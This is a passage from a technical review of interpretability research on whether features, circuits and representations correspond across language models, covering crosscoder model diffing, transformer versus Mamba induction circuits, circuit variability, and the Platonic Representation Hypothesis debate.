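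*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) takes a similar approach, translating each model's activations into a common space before training one SAE there. For the same input, two models shared about 24 of their 32 active features on average, an overlap score of about 0.6. The overlap was just as high for a model that was not used to train the SAE.

### Crosscoders and false differences

Researchers who want to know how two models differ often use a crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. For each feature, a crosscoder calculates one strength, f, from both models' activations and learns a direction in each model, d_A and d_B. Training minimises both reconstruction errors plus a penalty, which for each feature is proportional to

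f · (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖).

The lengths of the two directions show which model uses the feature. If d_B is close to zero, the feature seems to be specific to model A. Lindsey and colleagues compared the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet before and after fine-tuning. Of 1 million features, 4,000 to 5,000 seemed specific to each version, and most of these had no obvious interpretation.

In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain why features specific to one model tend to be polysemantic. Suppose a feature reduces the reconstruction error in one model by 5 and adds a penalty of 2, for a net benefit of 3. If the other model has the same feature, both numbers double and the net benefit is 6. When the dictionary is too small for every feature, it therefore contains mostly shared ones. A model-specific feature has to fire on many different things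 to provide enough benefit to be included. In the models they compared, such features fired about ten times as often as shared ones. In artificial data, this difference appeared when the dictionary was small and disappeared when it was large.

The penalty can also make shared features look specific to one model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this happens. If a concept is weaker in one model, the penalty may shrink its direction there to zero. Or the crosscoder may represent one shared concept with two features, one for each model, because the penalty is f‖d_A‖ + f‖d_B‖ either way.

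To detect such mistakes, Minder and colleagues took 3,176 features that seemed specific to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and measured how well they explained the activations of the original model. Most of these features also appeared in the original. The problem largely disappeared when they replaced the penalty with a limit on the number of active features, because representing one concept with two features then counts as two toward the limit. The new crosscoder's chat-specific features included several for different reasons to refuse a request and one for false statements by the user.

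### Reserving room for differences

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, addressed the competition from shared features by dividing the dictionary into sections for model A only, model B only, and both models. Each model's reconstruction uses its own section and the shared one. A feature in A's section has no direction in B, so a shared feature placed there can't improve both models' reconstructions. They call this design a dedicated-feature crosscoder.

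On artificial data with known differences, Jiralerspong and Bricken's method found more of the model-specific features than an ordinary crosscoder but usually gave more false alarms. They consider the extra false alarms acceptable for a safety check, where people can examine the candidates afterwards.

They then compared two pairs of language models:

| Model | Features reported as specific to it | Compared with |
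|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Agreement with the Chinese Communist Party; official positions on Taiwan and Hong Kong | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | American exceptionalism | Qwen3-8B |
| gpt-oss-20b | Refusal to reproduce copyrighted text; identity as ChatGPT | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Agreement with the Chinese Communist Party | gpt-oss-20b |

To verify these features, they strengthened or suppressed each one while the model wrote. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. It gave a more truthful answer when they suppressed the party feature and wrote propaganda when they strengthened it. Strengthening the copyright feature made gpt-oss-20b refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Suppressing it stopped the refusals, but the model mostly invented the text it was asked for.

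Jiralerspong and Bricken also tested whether the other model had an equivalent direction for each feature. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder, and used this map to transfer each feature. They then strengthened the feature in both models, and a language model rated how similar the effects were. All the main features got the highest possible score for exclusivity. Many supposedly exclusive features from an ordinary crosscoder got the lowest score, so the map could evidently transfer some features.

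These checks are convincing evidence that the features affect behaviour in one model and have no simple linear counterpart in the other. As Jiralerspong and Bricken point out, they don't show that Llama lacks the concept of agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, which it may represent in another way. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) adds that the method can't tell whether a developer trained a behaviour deliberately or the model picked it up from its data. Finding the party feature again in the DeepSeek model is weaker confirmation than it seems, because DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3-8B.

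This method's results also depend on the seed. Across five runs with different seeds or section sizes, the party feature appeared every time and the American exceptionalism feature appeared four times, while the narrower features about Chinese policy appeared in only two or three runs. Most features in the exclusive sections didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so the results are best treated as candidates to check.

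### Telling the model apart from the SAE

Comparing the features of two models requires a baseline from within one model. Suppose 40% of the features in an SAE for model A have a match in an SAE for model B. If only 50% would have a match in a second SAE for model A, most of the missing matches would occur even without a change of model. Differences in dictionary size can also reduce the number of matches because, as *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) notes, one feature in a small dictionary may split into several in a larger one.

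A network with random weights provides a low baseline for recurrence. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on an untrained copy of GPT-2, very few features recurred from seed to seed, yet automated explanations of these features could still get high scores. Recurrence is therefore better evidence that a feature reflects something the model has learned than a plausible explanation is. However, only an intervention like Jiralerspong and Bricken's can show that the model uses the feature.

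Failing to find a feature is weaker evidence, because the SAE may have divided the region differently, used the feature's place in the dictionary for a more common one, or left the information in its reconstruction error. That error can matter. Minder and colleagues tried to turn the original Gemma model's activations into those of the chat version. Over full responses, transferring the part the crosscoder failed to reconstruct worked slightly better than transferring the part it captured. At least half of the difference between the two models' behaviour may therefore lie outside the dictionary, where comparing features would not find it.

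## Whether a mechanism found in one model holds in another

Two models can share a feature and still compute it differently or use it for different purposes. To compare mechanisms, researchers have to find the circuit for a task in each model and decide whether the two circuits are the same. The largest architectural difference they have studied closely is between transformers and Mamba.

### A model that doesn't look back

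A transformer's attention heads can read from every earlier token, so each new token takes more work as the text gets longer. Mamba is a *state-space model*. Instead of looking back, it carries forward a state, a block of numbers whose size never changes, and updates it at each token:

new state = a · old state + b.

Each layer calculates a and b from its current input. The layer keeps what it has stored when a is close to 1 and b is close to 0, and discards it when a is close to 0. Before this update, a step called a short convolution mixes the current token with the three before it. Information from older tokens has to fit into the state.

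In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) used SAEs to compare Mamba with a transformer, because Mamba has no attention heads and hardly any counterpart to MLP neurons. They chose Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, which share training data and a tokenizer. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the activations after each layer of both models. They then ran 1 million tokens through both models and recorded each Pythia feature's highest correlation with any Mamba feature.

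To allow for chance matches and differences between seeds, Wang and colleagues also made three other comparisons.

| Pythia's features compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Random features that fire equally rarely | below 0.20 |
| Mamba's features | 0.681 |
| Features of a second Pythia with a different seed | 0.725 |
| Features from a second set of SAEs on the same Pythia | 0.806 |

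Retraining the SAEs alone lowered the average match score from 1 to 0.806. A new seed for the model lowered it by another 0.081, and a new architecture by only 0.044 more. For over 60% of Pythia's features, the best match in Mamba was about as good as the best match in the second Pythia. Models with 2.8 billion parameters gave a similar result. Matching features tended to appear at the same relative depth, so a feature in layer 5 of Pythia's 12 usually had its counterpart around layer 10 of Mamba's 24.

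This is good evidence that the two designs share many features, but the average slightly overstates Mamba's similarity because Mamba has twice as many layers as the second Pythia, and so twice as many candidate matches. The score also depends on how simple the features are. Features that fire on a single token match almost perfectly, while those for broader themes often correlate at only 0.3 to 0.8, even when both clearly respond to the same theme. Most features that scored below 0.2 had no recognisable meaning, so Wang and colleagues couldn't identify any feature unique to one design. Features in a third design, the recurrent model RWKV, had an average best correlation of only 0.49 with Pythia's, but without a second RWKV for comparison, it is unclear how much of the gap came from the seed.

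### Continuing a repeated sequence

If a text mentions "Marta Kowalski" and later "Marta", a good guess for the next word is "Kowalski". Transformers usually make this prediction with an *induction circuit* of two attention heads. A previous-token head in an early layer records, at the position of "Kowalski", that the preceding word was "Marta". When "Marta" appears again, an induction head in a later layer uses that record to find the position and copies "Kowalski" from it.

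Wang and colleagues looked for the equivalent in Mamba by taking activations from a text with a different token in place of B and inserting them into the normal run, one part at a time. Replacing a part that matters should lower B's score. The state in layer 17 lowered it by 8 to 10 points, and no other layer lowered it by much more than 2. Information about both A and B enters that state through the short convolution, but one token late, at the position after B. Wang and colleagues call this "off-by-one" and don't know why it happens.

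They conclude that the two designs implement the same induction algorithm, but acknowledge having no numerical measure of how similar the circuits are. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, found a difference that this description leaves out. They trained small models of seven designs on a simplified version of the task. Each prompt lists 32 pairs of keys and values, in the form A 2 C 3 F 9, then repeats one key, and the model has to give that key's value. The transformers solved the task perfectly, and the best Mamba gave the correct value a probability of 90% on average.

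Arora and colleagues then replaced the relevant key with another, which ruined the answer, and restored the original activation at a single position between the first and second layers. In the transformer, restoring the value's position brought the probability of the correct answer back to 100%, because the first layer had already copied the key there. In the best Mamba, restoring that position brought it back to only 5%, while restoring the final position, where the key is repeated, brought it back to 90%. Mamba's first layer had therefore already joined the key to its value and looked up the value, while the transformer needed a second layer for the lookup.

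Inside that layer, the short convolution joins the key to the value. Mamba failed completely when the researchers removed the convolution or shortened it to one token. The convolution brought the key to the value's position in only one of the Mamba models. This result fits the delay Wang and colleagues found.

The mechanism depends on the task as well as the architecture. In another task, a grammar generated the prompts, and keys no longer had to be next to their values. A Mamba without its convolution could learn this task, and it did so in two steps, as a transformer does.

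Whether Mamba and transformers use the same algorithm depends on how detailed the description is, as with networks that add numbers. Both link B to A, store the pair and look it up later. A researcher who knew the transformer's circuit would know which operations to look for in Mamba, but not which components perform them, at which positions or in how many layers.

### Four tasks in three transformers

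One might expect circuits to match better between transformers. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared three that use about 1 billion parameters per token: Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, which are dense, and OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture of experts. There were 118 prompts for the sequence task and 500 for each of the others:

- **Recipient:** "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary".
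- **Year:** "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" should continue with a number above 32.
- **Sequence:** the model continues a list of days, months, ordinals or numbers.
- **City:** "Anna lives in Paris. Tom lives in Rome. Anna lives in" should continue with "Paris".

Xu selected groups of attention heads by where they attend, such as to the previous token or to one of the two names. He replaced each group's output with its average and measured the change in accuracy. For the groups chosen to fit a particular task, he repeated the test with ten random sets of heads from the same layers. The table shows the group whose replacement lowered accuracy most, with the loss in percentage points.

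| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Previous-token heads (82) | Heads that attend to the giver (32) | Heads that attend to the recipient (18) |
| Year | Heads that attend to the first year (69) | No group had a clear effect | Previous-token heads (6) |
| Sequence | Heads chosen for attending to the latest item (38) | Heads chosen for attending to the latest item (81) | Previous-token heads (58) |
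| City | Mixed group, mostly induction heads (16) | Previous-token heads (32) | Previous-token heads (38) |

The recipient task gives the clearest contrast. All three models almost always ranked the recipient above the giver, but each depended most on a different kind of attention head. Removing the previous-token heads nearly destroyed Pythia's performance but made OLMoE 26 points more accurate.

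Xu concludes that no two of the 12 combinations have the same main group with a similar effect. This overstates the differences, because OLMo and OLMoE both relied mainly on previous-token heads in the city task, and to a similar degree. The sequence results for the dense models are also weak. Removing random heads from the same layers lowered OLMo's score by 58 points on average and Pythia's by 21, with wide variation. Much of the damage may therefore come from removing any heads in those layers.

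How much the models appear to differ also depends on the measure. When Xu removed the heads that attend to the giver from OLMoE, accuracy hardly changed, but the recipient's lead over the giver fell from 3.95 to 0.95 points. Judged by that lead, these heads matter in OLMoE as well as in OLMo. Pythia has a second route to the answer. Removing its recipient heads alone slightly improved accuracy, but removing them together with the giver heads lowered it by 53 points and made the model prefer the wrong name. The three models may therefore share more of their mechanism than comparing only their most important groups of heads suggests.

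Attention patterns alone would have been misleading. In Pythia, the five heads that best fitted the expected pattern for the city task were lowering accuracy, which rose from 49% to 86% when they were removed. Four of the five mainly attend to the first token of the text.

Xu suggests that mixtures of experts build many tasks on previous-token heads, since these ranked first in three of OLMoE's four tasks. In the year task, however, removing the eight previous-token heads lowered the score by only 1 point more than removing the five heads chosen for that task. A larger problem is that each model was trained only once, so nobody can tell whether the differences come from the architecture, the training text or chance.

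### How much circuits differ within one model

Some of the difference between two circuits can come from the search that finds them. To measure how much, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, searched the same model repeatedly. In their main task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of random words. They divided the words into four groups by frequency and added a mixed group as a control. They ran the search three times per group on each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

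The search starts with every connection between heads and MLP layers and deletes those that make little difference to the output. In the largest model, two circuits for the same word group overlapped by only 0.39, where 1 means identical connections. Two circuits for different groups had an average overlap of 0.37, so almost all of the apparent specialisation was variation from one search to the next.

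The circuits also worked on each other's inputs, and even connections found in only one group's circuits were useful for every group. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections that appeared in all five groups' circuits, then added those found in only one group's. In the largest model, this addition raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that group's own words and by 73 on the other groups' words.

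A core of connections found for at least three of the five groups achieved almost all of the full circuits' accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. A stricter core contained only the connections found for all five groups. Previous-token heads were especially common in it, and in the largest model it also involved all 25 heads with the attention pattern of an induction head. Keeping every outgoing connection of each component in the stricter core, as many studies do, made the largest model look 85 percentage points more accurate than keeping only the connections in the core.

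To check whether the tests were too crude to detect real specialisation, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The same tests found separate mechanisms in these models. The researchers didn't test for specialisation at particular token positions or among the features inside a component.

Comparisons of circuits between models, like comparisons of SAE features, need a same-model baseline. If two searches of the same model agree on only 39% of connections, a low overlap between two models is weak evidence that their mechanisms differ. Within one model, researchers can settle whether two circuits use different mechanisms by testing one circuit on the other's inputs. They can't simply move a circuit into another model, because its attention heads have no fixed counterparts there.

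### Which constructs get their own neurons

Another way to compare models is to investigate the same questions in each one separately, without matching their parts. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) did this for two models that write code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, using 58 constructs from Python and 57 from Rust.

For each construct, such as a `for` loop, Wilam wrote prompts that contain it but vary everything else, and recorded which MLP neurons were active on all of them. He then removed the neurons that also respond to the keyword when it isn't serving as that construct, for instance when "for" appears in a comment. The share that remains is the *concept fraction*. If 200 neurons respond to every loop and 150 of them also respond to "for" outside a loop, the fraction is 0.25.

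Constructs with high fractions in one model tended to have high fractions in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. For both languages, however, the fraction peaked around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 of 32 in DeepSeek. The groups of neurons also grew differently from layer to layer. For six simple Python keywords, such as `import` and `break`, Qwen had a burst of active neurons in layers 2 and 3, while DeepSeek had almost none before layer 10.

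Wilam concludes that different models represent the same things, but not in the same places or in the same way. This distinction is useful in practice, since someone who probes or edits layer 18 in DeepSeek because that layer worked in Qwen would probably miss the right place. But the evidence for both parts of the conclusion is limited.

The agreement on "what" concerns a ranking, not the neurons. It may partly come from using the same prompts for both models. Wilam attributes the fractions largely to how ambiguous a keyword is in ordinary text, which doesn't depend on the model. Wilam also doesn't compare two seeds, so it's unclear whether 0.64 is close to the highest agreement to expect.

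The difference in layers may depend on the cut-off for counting a neuron as active. Wilam used the same cut-off for both models, an absolute value above 0.5, but one model may produce larger values than the other. Linear probes could tell constructs from bare keywords with at least 97.6% accuracy in every layer of Qwen, so the peak shows where strongly active neurons are most specific to a construct, not where the information first appears.

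Wilam ran a causal test only for Qwen on Python. Removing the relevant neurons had a clearly specific effect for four of the seven constructs reported in detail and a marginal one for two. For the seventh, `break`, removing random neurons had a larger effect than removing the relevant ones.

The result on layers seems to conflict with the matching depths that Wang and colleagues found for Pythia and Mamba. Those models learned from the same text, whereas Qwen and DeepSeek differ in text, training and design. The two studies also measure depth differently. A mechanism's depth may therefore carry over between closely matched training runs but not between models from different companies.

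### Five ways in which mechanisms can correspond

These studies disagree partly because "the same mechanism" can mean several things. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott argues that researchers should say along which lines they expect a finding to hold in other models. He proposes five *axes of correspondence*:

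- *Functional:* parts of both models do the same job.
- *Developmental:* the parts appear at a similar point in training.
- *Positional:* they sit in the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
- *Relational:* they work with other parts in the same way.
- *Configurational:* they occupy similar regions of the space of possible weights or activations.

He treats only the functional axis as necessary, because different systems can do the same job in different ways. Agreement on the other axes gives more reason to think two mechanisms are alike.

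Trott also suggests two criteria for choosing mechanisms that are likely to generalise. What the mechanism does should be closely tied to the model's input tokens and to predicting the next token, rather than based on a human category. It should also be simple enough to serve as a building block for more abstract behaviour. Induction heads meet both criteria, since copying a repeated sequence directly helps prediction, and some of these heads may match words of the same type as well as exact repetitions.

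He tested two of the axes on previous-token heads in Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine seeds each. At 16 points during each model's training, he measured the largest share of attention that any head gave to the preceding token. In nearly every case, this share rose sharply after about 1,000 steps, or roughly 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. Larger models started slightly earlier, rose faster and reached a higher peak. The layer containing the strongest heads varied more. In the smallest model, it was layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others.

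Trott reports that the curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly, so the shared starting point is better evidence than these correlations. But all the models came from the Pythia family and had the same training text, so the shared starting point could reflect how Pythia models are trained rather than something general about transformers. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to predictions.

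### One claim, five answers

Suppose a researcher reports that a model has induction heads. The axes show which parts of that claim are likely to hold elsewhere.

| Axis | What would have to carry over | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Something finds the earlier occurrence and copies what followed | Holds in transformers of many sizes; Mamba does it without attention heads |
| Developmental | The ability appears at a similar point in training | In Xu's three models, the heads form within the first 0.3–2% of the training tokens |
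| Positional | The heads have similar places | Relative depth is often similar, but the exact heads change with the seed |
| Relational | A previous-token head supplies the information | Holds in transformers, partly by definition; in Mamba, a convolution takes over |
| Configurational | The heads occupy a similar region of weight space | Trott cites no evidence for induction heads |

Researchers studying another transformer can reasonably expect induction heads to form early in training and can look for previous-token heads that feed them, but they can't assume these heads will be in the same places.

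Even a match on most axes doesn't show what a model uses its induction heads for. Removing these heads lowered the scores of Xu's models by at most 3 points in the recipient task. In the city task, it lowered OLMo's score by 18 points and Pythia's by 14, but lowered OLMoE's no more than removing random heads did. All three models have induction heads, but a researcher who assumed from the OLMo result that they were also important in OLMoE would have been wrong.

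Trott argues that even if automated tools can soon map each new model from scratch, researchers will still need to generalise, because they will need a way to describe what the maps have in common. The repeated searches by Bayat Makou and colleagues strengthen his argument. If a tool returns a different circuit each time researchers run it on the same model, they need a standard for deciding which differences matter.

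### The models that nobody has compared

Four of the six studies discussed here use Pythia models, which are popular because their training text, intermediate versions and extra seeds are public. Much of the evidence for generality therefore comes from one family with one training recipe. Trott points out that the models available to researchers were mostly built for commercial or particular research purposes, so they aren't a representative sample of possible models. Sharkey and colleagues list studying a broader range of models and model families among the field's open problems.

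There is also little evidence from large models. The comparisons of complete circuits only cover models with up to about 1.4 billion parameters, and the code models have about 7 billion. Xu's idea about mixtures of experts is based on one such model, and Wilam's two styles of processing are based on one example of each.

To separate the effect of architecture from the effects of text and chance, researchers would have to train several designs on the same text, with several seeds of each, and compare their circuits. Wang and colleagues came close to this for features, comparing one Mamba model with two copies of Pythia, but they analyzed the induction circuit in only one Mamba model. Arora and colleagues trained many models of each design under the same conditions, but only on artificial tasks. It therefore remains untested whether the circuits that language models learn from ordinary text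 differ more between designs than between seeds.

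## Similarity of whole representations, and translation between models

Comparing circuits takes a lot of work for each task, and comparing features requires dictionaries that change from run to run. An easier approach is to run the same inputs through two models and check whether both represent the same pairs of inputs as similar. Researchers can do this for hundreds of pairs of models without identifying any neurons, features or circuits. They can also compare an image model with a text model.

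### Two measures and four pictures

Suppose three models each represent a picture as two coordinates, and each places pictures of a cat, a dog, a car and a bus at the corners of a rectangle, with the cat diagonally opposite the bus.

| Model | Distance from cat to dog | Distance from cat to car |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 2.2 |
| C | 2.2 | 2 |

*Neighbour overlap* is the share of an item's k nearest neighbours that are the same in both models, averaged over all items. With k = 1, the overlap between models A and B is 1, because both pair the cat with the dog and the car with the bus. The overlap between B and C is 0, because C pairs the cat with the car.

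*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) compares all the pairwise similarities. For each model, one shifts the vectors so that their mean is zero and then calculates the dot product of every pair of items. This gives a table K with a row and a column for each item. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables:

CKA = (K_A · K_B) / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖),

where K_A · K_B means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The cat's rows are:

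| Model | Cat | Dog | Car | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | −8 | −10 |
| B | 2.21 | 0.21 | −0.21 | −2.21 |
| C | 2.21 | −0.21 | 0.21 | −2.21 |

The other rows contain the same numbers in a different order, so the cat's row is enough to calculate the CKA score. The score is 9.68/9.86, or 0.98, for B and C, and 0.84 for A and B. B and C score higher even though they share no nearest neighbours. Their rectangles are almost the same shape, but the small difference in distances swaps every nearest neighbour.

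### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they have different training data, objectives and kinds of input. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. Images and texts are the shadows, and the events that produced them are the real objects. Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence:

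- Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so more general training leaves models less choice.
- If there is a best representation, larger models are more likely to find it.
- Networks tend to learn simple solutions, and this tendency may be stronger in larger networks.

They also worked out an idealised case. Some models learn which observations tend to occur close together. Under certain assumptions, the dot product of the vectors for observations a and b ends up as

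log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + a constant.

The fraction measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. If every event produced exactly one image and one text, these fractions would be the same for images and texts, and both models would learn the same table of dot products. Real images and texts don't correspond this exactly. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that no description fully conveys a solar eclipse, and that a belief in freedom of speech is hard to photograph.

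Huh and colleagues based their evidence partly on 78 image models, where the more capable models had more similar representations. They also gave images from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models, and calculated the neighbour overlap with k = 10. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, but the highest score was 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0.01 is chance. CKA showed only a weak trend. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a major difference between the models.

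### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (February 2026) that larger models can get higher similarity scores even if their representations are unrelated. One reason is width, because the CKA of two unrelated sets of vectors is above zero and grows roughly with the number of dimensions divided by the number of items. In the comparison of images and captions, that ratio ranged from 0.19 to 8. The chance level of neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours and n items, whatever the width.

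The other reason is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score, so two 12-layer models give 144 chances of a high score, and two 48-layer models give 2,304.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with *null calibration*, which works as follows for images and captions:

1. Calculate the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
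2. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their images. Use the same shuffled order in every layer.
3. Recalculate the score for every pair of layers and again keep the highest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few hundred times. The threshold is the value that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
5. Calculate (real score − threshold) / (1 − threshold), and count negative results as zero.

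If the real score is 0.40 and the threshold is 0.25, the calibrated score is 0.15/0.75, or 0.20.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA restricted to short distances showed no agreement after calibration, so the models seemed to agree on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. They named this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

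### How fine the agreement is

The neighbour result soon drew criticism too. In April, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Back into Plato's Cave* that the original test used only 1,024 images. In a set that small, the nearest neighbour of a picture of a car may simply be the only other car. With millions of images, a vision model can find a car in the same pose while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so their choices don't match even though both are reasonable.

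Koepke and colleagues compared the vision model DINOv2 with a language model, keeping k at 10. The overlap fell from 0.135 with 1,024 images to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. When k was instead 1% of the collection, the overlap between vision and language stayed stable as the collection grew. The two kinds of model therefore seem to share broad categories but not finer distinctions.

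Longer captions helped only up to 100 to 250 words, so missing detail doesn't fully explain the gap. Koepke and colleagues also tested more recent language models. Models that scored better on four reasoning and knowledge benchmarks were no longer more similar to DINOv2, but the trend partly continued on two tests of ordinary language prediction.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, from May, suggests why neighbours could match between models when distances don't. It assumes that every model represents an object as a sum of directions for its attributes. A cat and a dog share many attributes, such as fur and four legs, so they end up close together in any good model. But one model may give fur a longer vector than another does, which changes the distances. Random error from limited training data also adds differences. If this is right, representations of common words should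 match more closely between models than those of rare words, and they did. The differences were consistent with an error proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency, so a word that is 100 times as common would have a tenth of the error.

### Connections or distances

By September, the dispute had moved to what "global" agreement means. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the earlier comparison had changed two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore adds a global measure that ignores exact distances. It builds a minimum spanning tree for each model, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the items, and counts the links that both models' trees contain.

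After calibration, the overlap between trees rose with model ability, much as neighbour overlap did. You and colleagues then required shared links to have similar lengths, by giving each one the weight

exp(−|log(length in X / length in Y)| / τ),

where X and Y are the two models, after rescaling, and a smaller τ is stricter. At τ = 0.1, a link that is 10% longer in one model counts for 0.39. The scores fell to 39% of their original value for neighbours and 35% for trees. At τ = 0.01, they fell to about 6% for both. Stricter rules always lower the scores, so the more informative result is that the rise with model ability also flattened. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on distances.

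In October, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) challenged the evidence for global convergence. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour. About 88% of the links that two trees shared were these nearest-neighbour links, so the measure mostly repeats neighbour overlap with k = 1. The other shared links were more common than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that their number increased with model size.

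### When the correction removes the trend

Shi and colleagues also found a problem with the calibration that had seemed to rule out global convergence. The chance level of CKA is highest in layers whose activations vary along many directions. After shuffling, the highest score usually comes from one of these layers, even if the best real match is elsewhere. The threshold can therefore rise faster with model size than the real score does.

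Suppose a small model's best score is 0.30 and its threshold is 0.10. A large model's best score is 0.40, but one of its other layers raises the threshold to 0.30. After calibration, the small model scores 0.22 and the large model scores 0.14, so the large model now has the lower score.

Something similar happened in real models. The table shows rank correlations between a language model's size and its CKA score with vision models.

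| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best pair, the trend had the same direction after calibration as before in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

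The maximum may not be the only cause. On LLaMA-1, calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum also reversed the trend, which Shi and colleagues had not expected. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA each have only three sizes, too few for a statistically significant trend. Data preparation also mattered. In the middle layers of BLOOMZ, leaving out a step that limits extreme activations changed the CKA trend from 0.70 to −1.00 and the neighbour trend from 0.84 to −0.92. A trend that depends on such a choice is weak evidence for any of these hypotheses.

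Shi and colleagues attribute part of the result with 15 million images to a change of scale, because the ten nearest neighbours lie closer together in a larger collection. In their test with up to 16,384 images, vision and language models lost most of their overlap as the collection grew, while Pythia models that differed only in their random seed lost almost none. This supports Koepke and colleagues' view that vision and language models differ in fine detail. There is good evidence that the models broadly agree about which things are similar, but even that agreement is far from complete.

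### Joining two models

*Stitching* tests whether one model can use another's representation, which a similarity score doesn't show. Researchers run an input through the first layers of model A, translate the resulting vector with a simple map, and pass it to the remaining layers of model B. If the combined model works well, A's vector evidently contains what B's later layers need, in a form that the map can translate.

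Huh and colleagues describe early experiments by Lenc and Vedaldi, who joined, or "stitched," image classifiers together in 2015. Two networks trained on different sets of images still worked well together, and early layers were easier to exchange than later ones. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) provides some theoretical support by bounding the error after stitching based on how similar the two models' tables of pairwise similarities are.

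Stitching can also succeed when the representations differ. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, joined a late layer of one small image classifier to a much earlier layer of another and still got high accuracy, even though the second network's layers were repeating work that the first had already done. They suspect that the map produced vectors different from those the second network normally receives, but that led to the same answers. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) also warns that successful stitching need not come from similar representations.

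The risk is greatest when researchers train the map to produce correct answers, and smaller when they train it only to reproduce model B's activations. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) takes the second approach for three pairs of language models. Each map multiplies the vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector. The table shows the loss on ordinary web text.

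| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller, then larger | Larger, then smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Every combined model did worse than the smaller model alone, though only barely in one case. Chen and colleagues describe the performance as close to that of the original models, but starting in the smaller Gemma model and finishing in the larger one gave a perplexity 2.5 times that of the larger model. The combined models can still predict text, so the maps carry over much of what the later layers need, but they also lose a good deal.

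Translating a vector from the smaller model to the larger one and back raised the loss by less than 1%. This is weaker evidence of similarity than it looks, because training rewarded the two maps for undoing each other. A map and its inverse would keep the loss low even if the two models had nothing in common.

### Moving feature directions

The same maps can transfer a single direction from one model to another. Chen and colleagues trained linear probes on Pythia 70M for eight text-classification tasks. These probes were about as accurate on activations translated from Pythia 160M as probes trained directly on Pythia 160M.

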